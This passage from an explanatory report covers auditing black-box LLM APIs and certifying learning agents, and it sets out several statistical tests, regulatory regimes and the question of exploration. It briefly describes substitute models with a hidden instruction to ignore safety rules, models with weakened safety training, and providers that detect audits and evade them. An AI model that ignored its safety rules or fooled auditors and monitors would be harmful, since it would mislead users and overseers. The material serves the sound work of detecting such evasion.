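The rank-based uniformity test needs more access to the reference model but fewer repeated queries. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API once and to a local copy 100 times. They score each answer by averaging the logarithms of the ranks the local copy gives its tokens among the possible next tokens. They then find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest. If the API's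 scores fall near one end too often, the models differ. The auditor needs the local copy's token probabilities, so the test works only for models with published weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared the tests using 100 API calls each. They assumed that a dishonest provider sends some fraction of requests to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over all fractions from 0 to 1. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

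| Substitute | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit weights | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Llama, 4-bit weights | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same three models, 8-bit weights | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Gemma and Mistral with a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

Both tests mostly missed the 8-bit versions. Model Equality Testing can also react to trivial differences. It flagged one provider every time because the provider's answers lacked a leading space. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

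A provider that recognises an audit can send the auditor's requests to the genuine model. The rank-based test makes this harder because it uses ordinary user queries and never repeats one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a cheaper test that may be easier to recognise. They repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers, and compare its answer frequencies with those of a trusted version. This can distinguish models because they favour different numbers even when asked to choose at random. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. However, a change in the provider's settings can trigger an alarm even if the model is the same.

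Passing any of these tests is weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on companies that resell access to models, warns that the test covers only the sampled prompts, so a pass does not certify the service. A pass also does not rule out that a few individual answers were steered. Detecting that requires a shared-seed check like that of Karvonen and colleagues.

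### When the agent changes between trials

Repeated trials are easiest to interpret when the system stays the same, but auditors often can't be sure that it will. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They sent a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the next token, instead of collecting text. At GPT-4.1 prices, these hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The checks were also much better at detecting small changes, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.670. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported probabilities.

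An auditor of an exploring agent would benefit from seeing its action probabilities. She needs about 1,400 visits to estimate a probability of 1/6 from visits alone with a typical error of 0.01, but only one visit if the operator reports the probability.

The rule of three still holds for a changing agent, but it bounds only the average harm rate over the trials. Suppose the auditor makes ten visits a day for 30 days and sees no harm. She can conclude that the average rate was below 1%. But if the operator switched on the last day to a new version that harms 10% of visitors, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten of that day's visits were harmless.

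### When the agent learns from the probes

An auditor can also change the agent's probabilities herself. On the two-headline site, after one click on A and one failure for B, the probability of showing B is 1/6. If she then makes ten visits without clicking, and eight show A and two show B, the beliefs become Beta(2,9) for A and Beta(1,4) for B. At the next update, the probability of showing B rises to 49%.

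Ten visits to a busy site would make little difference among thousands of others, but in a personal feed, the probing account may supply most of the data the agent has about that user. Earlier trials can therefore affect later ones. Hannák and colleagues found this on Google, where searching for "hawaii" changed the results when they searched for a clothing shop soon afterwards. The effect vanished after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

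Using a new account for each probe also helps, although platforms may block these accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Alternatively, the operator could leave the auditor's visits out of the agent's data. To avoid special treatment, the auditor should tell the operator which visits were hers only after the agent has made its decisions, but before its next update.

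### Betting against a changing system

The betting method that gives valid bounds from logs also works for live probes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use it to test whether a system treats two groups equally on average. In the headline example, the auditor sends a woman's account and a man's account in each round and multiplies her stake by

1 + λ·(Y_w − Y_m),

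where Y_w is 1 if the woman sees B and 0 otherwise, and Y_m is the same for the man. If B is equally likely for both, the game is fair, and she again raises the alarm only if her stake reaches 20. With probabilities of 3/10 and 1/6 and λ = 0.5, the stake grows by about 2% per round and typically reaches 20 after about 150 rounds.

A fixed λ works badly if the unequal treatment starts late. During 1,000 rounds in which both groups had a probability of 1/6, the auditor would lose almost her whole stake, and she would then need about 2,000 more rounds to recover. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust λ after each round, using only earlier results, so that the bets stay small until a difference appears. If the groups' averages differ by at least Δ from some point on, the expected delay in detecting it is at most of the order of

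(1/Δ²)·ln(1/(αΔ²)) rounds,

where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm.

In a trial on US census data, a fair model ran for 400 rounds and was then replaced by an unfair one. A betting-based test kept false alarms within the set limit. Conventional tests run at regular intervals sometimes exceeded it, even when corrected for repeated testing, because they assume that the source of the data doesn't change.

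The method remains valid even if the agent learns from the probes, provided that both groups have the same expected treatment in every round, given everything that has happened so far. Long-lived accounts can violate this condition even if the agent is unbiased, because one account may happen to see more of B early on and the agent may then treat it differently. Using new accounts in each round avoids the problem. An alarm shows only that the system treated the groups differently at some point. The difference may have since disappeared, and the test can miss one that disappears quickly.

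An alarm at every small change would be useless for an agent that is supposed to keep learning. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) add a tolerance, ε, in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They send the same prompts to an approved model and to its current version, score the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and bet on the difference between the scores. They divide the stake by e^ε for each prompt, so the stake tends to grow only if the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance.

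Researchers set the tolerance to zero and tested models whose safety training they had partly undone. The test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The auditor needs API access to both the approved version and the one being tested, so the operator has to keep the approved version available.

She also has to choose what to monitor. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as reducing a system's activity to a series of scores and raising an alarm when their distribution shifts. On the headline site, B's share of the views is a poor score because it is meant to change as the agent learns. Complaints per view of B would be a better score, since that rate should stay about the same however often the agent shows B.

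## Certifying an agent that is random and still learning

Monitoring can catch a harmful change after it has happened, but a certifier must decide before launch whether people may use the agent. Her decision has to cover action probabilities that nobody has calculated yet. How long her certificate stays valid depends on what she certifies.

### What a certificate can cover

A certificate can cover the actions the agent may take, the probabilities it may assign to those actions, the harm it causes, or the way it learns.

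| Object of the certificate | Assumptions | After the next update |
|---|---|---|
| The set of possible actions | The agent can't edit the list, and no later step adds to it | Still valid |
| Limits on the action probabilities | Clipping is the last step before the draw, the draws are honest and nothing overrides them | Still valid |
| A measured harm rate | The trials resembled real use, people respond as they did then, and the agent's probabilities are the same | Out of date |
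| The learning procedure | The operator runs the certified code on genuine data, in conditions like those the certifier considered | Still valid, but the new policy may be a bad one |

Certificates that stay valid longest guarantee less. For example, a certifier can confirm from the code that a health app removes every night-time reminder from the available options before the agent chooses, but a long series of permitted daytime prompts may still drive users away. A harm rate gives the public more information, but an update to the agent can make it wrong.

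She can keep a measured harm rate valid for longer by also capping the agent's probabilities. Suppose the two-headline site showed B to 50 randomly chosen visitors out of 300 and A to the other 250, and none were harmed. By the rule of three, B harms at most 6% of visitors and A at most 1.2%. If the software never gives B a probability above 10% for anyone, B can add at most 0.6 percentage points to the site's harm rate, so the total is at most 1.8%, whatever the agent learns. Without the cap, the total could reach 7.2% if the agent learned to show each headline to exactly the people it harms. The 6% and 1.2% bounds each have 95% confidence, so the bound on the total has at least 90%.

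### Slot machines

Casino regulators have certified random machines for decades. Nevada's requirements are in the state Gaming Commission's Regulation 14, and many other jurisdictions use GLI-11, a standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International.

For the random generator, Nevada requires a chi-squared test at the 95% confidence level. The test compares how often each outcome came up with how often it should have, by adding up

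(observed − expected)² / expected

over all the outcomes. A large total suggests that the odds are wrong. A perfect generator still fails one such test in twenty, so a single failure proves little. Passing doesn't prove that the draws are unpredictable, either. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, produces evenly spread numbers, but anyone who sees 624 of its raw outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. GLI-11 therefore also requires a generator that can withstand an attacker who knows its source code.

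On an ordinary Nevada slot machine, the probability of each symbol must be constant, and the result must not depend detectably on earlier games or the size of the bet. The machine must also return at least 75% of the money bet, in theory, on every type of wager. A laboratory can check the return by calculation. For example, a machine with three reels of 20 equally likely positions each has 8,000 combinations. If the prizes for a one-credit bet total 7,200 credits across all the combinations, the machine returns exactly 90%. If a single game's payout had a standard deviation of 10 credits, the laboratory would need to play about 3.8 million games to measure the return to within one percentage point.

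GLI-11 also requires that an inspector be able to recall at least the last ten games and read running totals of bets and payouts, which she can compare with the theoretical return. Once the machine has selected an outcome, Nevada forbids it to make any further decision that changes the displayed result.

Parts of this carry over to a learning agent. A laboratory can certify the agent's random number generator in the same way, because learning doesn't affect it, and the ban on further decisions would rule out the overrides that corrupt a bandit's log. The requirement for fixed odds doesn't carry over, because a learner's probabilities are meant to change with earlier results. Calculating the odds for every possible state is also impractical. With ten headlines, the agent's beliefs depend on 20 counts of clicks and non-clicks, which have about 10^40 possible combinations after a thousand readers.

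Even a complete list of states wouldn't be enough. A laboratory testing a slot machine knows the consequences of every outcome because the manufacturer decides what each combination pays. Nobody decides how a patient will respond to a reminder, so a laboratory wouldn't know the consequences of sending one.

### How far a test result carries

If p_a is the probability of action a, and h_a is the fraction of people it harms, the agent's harm rate is

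H = Σ p_a·h_a, summed over the actions a.

If an update moves a total probability of d from some actions to others, the harm rate H can rise by as much as d, which happens when the new choices always cause harm and the old ones never did. On the headline site, a single reader's response can raise B's probability from 1/6 to 3/10, so d is 0.133. A certifier who had measured a harm rate of at most 1% could guarantee only that the rate after such an update is at most 14.3%. If she also knew that B harms at most 6% of visitors, the rise would be at most 0.8 percentage points.

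An operator can cap the size of each update, but the changes add up. Suppose each update can move at most 0.1 percentage points of probability, the measured harm rate is at most 1%, and the certificate allows 2%. Without separate limits on the harm from each action, each update could raise the harm rate by 0.1 points, so the operator has to test again after ten updates. On the MSN homepage, where servers received a new policy every five minutes, ten updates would take 50 minutes.

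The harm each action causes can also change without any update. A reminder to go for a run is safer in May than during a heatwave, and a certificate based on tests in May would not reflect the difference.

### Certifying the update rule

The certifier can examine the rule that produces the policies instead of testing every policy. Clinical trials already do something similar. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a trial's protocol has to specify the agent's logic in advance, and that researchers are usually not allowed to change it once the trial begins. The update rule therefore has to run without manual adjustment and remain stable as new data arrive.

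Before launch, they recommend testing candidate agents in a digital twin, a simulator built from the data of earlier deployments. Researchers can vary the size of the treatment's effect, the differences between users, how much conditions drift over time, and the amount of missing or late data. Three settings for each of these four factors give 81 simulated environments. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a disaster in one environment put the chance of a disaster there below about 1%, so testing all 81 takes 24,300 runs. Making the runs longer doesn't reduce the number needed, because a few unlucky rewards at the start can spoil an entire run. If a thousand hospitals used the agent, a 1% chance of disaster at each would still mean about ten disasters.

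After launch, the operator has to show that the certified rule is the one in use. An inspector can compare a hash of the running code with a hash of the approved code, as casino regulators do with slot machines. The agent's parameters will have changed since approval, so the inspector has to check them by recomputing the updates from the log. Ghosh and colleagues recommend keeping the development, testing and live systems strictly separate. Otherwise a partly tested change can get into a running trial, and analysts may later be unable to explain the agent's behaviour.

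The certificate can require each new policy to pass an automatic check before release, but frequent updates give the check many chances to miss a harmful policy. If a faulty learner produced a harmful policy at every update, a check that missed 5% of them would let through about 14 a day at MSN's update rate. The certificate should therefore limit the total harm over a period as well as the check's error rate. It should also specify which alarms stop the learning, who responds to them and which fixed policy takes over.

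A sound learning rule can still produce a bad policy. If a rival's fake visitors never click on B, the agent will learn to avoid B, even though every update matches its replay. Trella and colleagues point out that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial, when they can analyse whether its actions worked. Until then, the certificate depends on simulations and on the operator's ability to respond to alarms.

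The approved rule can also contain a mistake, like the MiWaves bug that made the agent misread the time of day, and correcting it means departing from that rule. A certificate should state in advance who may fix such a mistake and which tests the fixed version must pass, because the operator may need to act within hours.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has provisions for systems that keep learning, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The headline site would probably not count as high-risk.

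Most high-risk systems on the market before these dates fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether an agent's own learning could count as such a change. An operator could argue that the design includes the update rule, which stays the same.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the purposes of the logs, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications. The article doesn't mention random seeds or action probabilities, so a provider might comply with it and still have a log that nobody can replay.

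Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If a provider deletes them after six months, an auditor who arrives after two years can't repeat the agent's learning from the beginning, but she could start from a later update if the provider had saved the parameters.

The Act also covers feedback loops. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning to remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will shape the system's later inputs. Every bandit agent has a loop of this general kind, because its choices determine which data it receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can cause a distribution shift, in which the data a system receives no longer resemble the data it learned from.

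Random exploration can help an operator meet this duty, because an analyst can use the logged probabilities to correct for the agent's preferences.

The European Commission's *Article 43* matters most for certification. After any substantial modification, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined and documented it at the initial assessment. This exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance". A provider who documents only the update rule may fall short, because the rule alone doesn't determine how well the agent will perform. The provider would have a stronger case if they also documented limits on the probabilities and a minimum level of performance.

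For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment without an outside body. Where outside assessors take part, the Digital Omnibus gives them a separate category for AI systems that learn from their environment.

### Medical devices, aircraft and drug trials

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, their benefits and risks, and the tests each must pass. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a change needs no new application if it follows the approved plan. A change that departs significantly from the plan probably needs one.

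The guidance, which isn't binding, includes devices that update themselves automatically. For these, the FDA suggests that manufacturers limit the range of updates. It also wants to know how often the device will change, and whether it will change the same way everywhere or adapt to each clinic or patient. But it recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which suits yearly retraining better than constant learning. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, all the AI devices on the market when the guidance came out were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. The FDA issued a new version in August 2025, and StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, reports that it still covers automatic updates.

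The manufacturer of an exploring device could set the boundaries by limiting the probability of each choice, then test the device at those limits. Suppose the device chooses between two settings and always gives each a probability between 20% and 80%. For any one kind of patient, the harm rate is a weighted average of the two settings' rates, so it is highest at one end of the range. Tests at both ends therefore cover every policy the device could learn in between, provided earlier choices don't affect how patients respond later.

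European aviation guidance has been more restrictive. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that keep learning in service. EASA has since proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A developer can train such a system in a simulator and then freeze it, so this addition doesn't necessarily mean that aircraft could learn in flight.

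EASA is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency's first formal proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Regulators want treatment assignments in drug trials to be random but reproducible. The international guideline E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), recommends that the sponsor be able to reproduce the randomization schedule, the list that assigns each participant a treatment. The sponsor should keep the list secure, because a doctor who knew the next treatment could choose whom to enrol based on it.

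The sponsor can't write a complete schedule for a learning agent in advance, because the agent's probabilities depend on the results of earlier treatments. But the sponsor can generate the random draws beforehand and seal them. In the Oralytics trial, the sealed list would have held 11,060 numbers, one for each decision. An auditor could have used the list and the logged probabilities to reproduce every choice the agent made.

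Removing the randomness could make approval harder. Some trials assign treatments to keep the groups balanced, and E9 recommends including a random element in every such assignment instead of making it deterministically. The same concern applies to a UCB agent, because a doctor who knew the results so far could work out the next treatment.

### Whether to ban exploration

One could argue that a system able to injure people should never explore on them. When an agent explores, it may give someone an option it estimates to be worse, mainly to benefit later users. Participants in a clinical trial agree to this, and an ethics board reviews the plan, but a patient might not know that their insulin pump was experimenting with the dose.

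It is also hard to gather enough evidence that a rare exploratory action is safe. Aviation authorities generally require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If an autopilot tried an alternative manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 each hour, the manoeuvre would have to cause a catastrophe less than once in a million uses. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about three million uses without a catastrophe. Engineers could run these trials in a sufficiently accurate simulator, but could hardly run them on passenger flights.

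A ban on exploration would leave a system unable to detect that its choices have become poor. Suppose the headline site has settled on A, which has a click rate of 60%, and shows it to everyone. B's click rate then rises from 50% to 70%, perhaps because of a change in the news. The log still shows 60% for A, so nothing looks wrong, but the site gets 100,000 fewer clicks from the next million readers than it would have by showing B.

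If the site had shown B to 1% of readers, it would have needed about 180 views of B, or 18,000 readers in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. As long as B was the worse headline, this exploration would have reduced clicks by only 1,000 per million readers.

Monitoring can show that the option the system uses is getting worse, but not whether the alternatives are better. If a hospital's system always recommends the same antibiotic, doctors will see the cure rate fall as resistance spreads, but they may have little recent evidence about other antibiotics. Some evidence will come from doctors who ignore the recommendation, but if they do so mainly for their sickest patients, the alternatives will look worse than they are.

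A regulator can ban exploration in everyday use but allow it in separate trials with volunteers. The system then stays frozen between trials. With one trial a year, a change that could happen at any time would go undetected for six months on average, and longer if the trial took time to produce a result.

This delay is worth accepting for an aircraft or an insulin pump, where a single bad choice can kill someone and simulators or supervised trials can provide much of the evidence. It is harder to justify for headlines or toothbrushing prompts, where a bad choice does little harm and people's responses change quickly. A regulator who bans exploration in service should also set a date for the next trial, and the system's certificate should expire if the trial doesn't take place.
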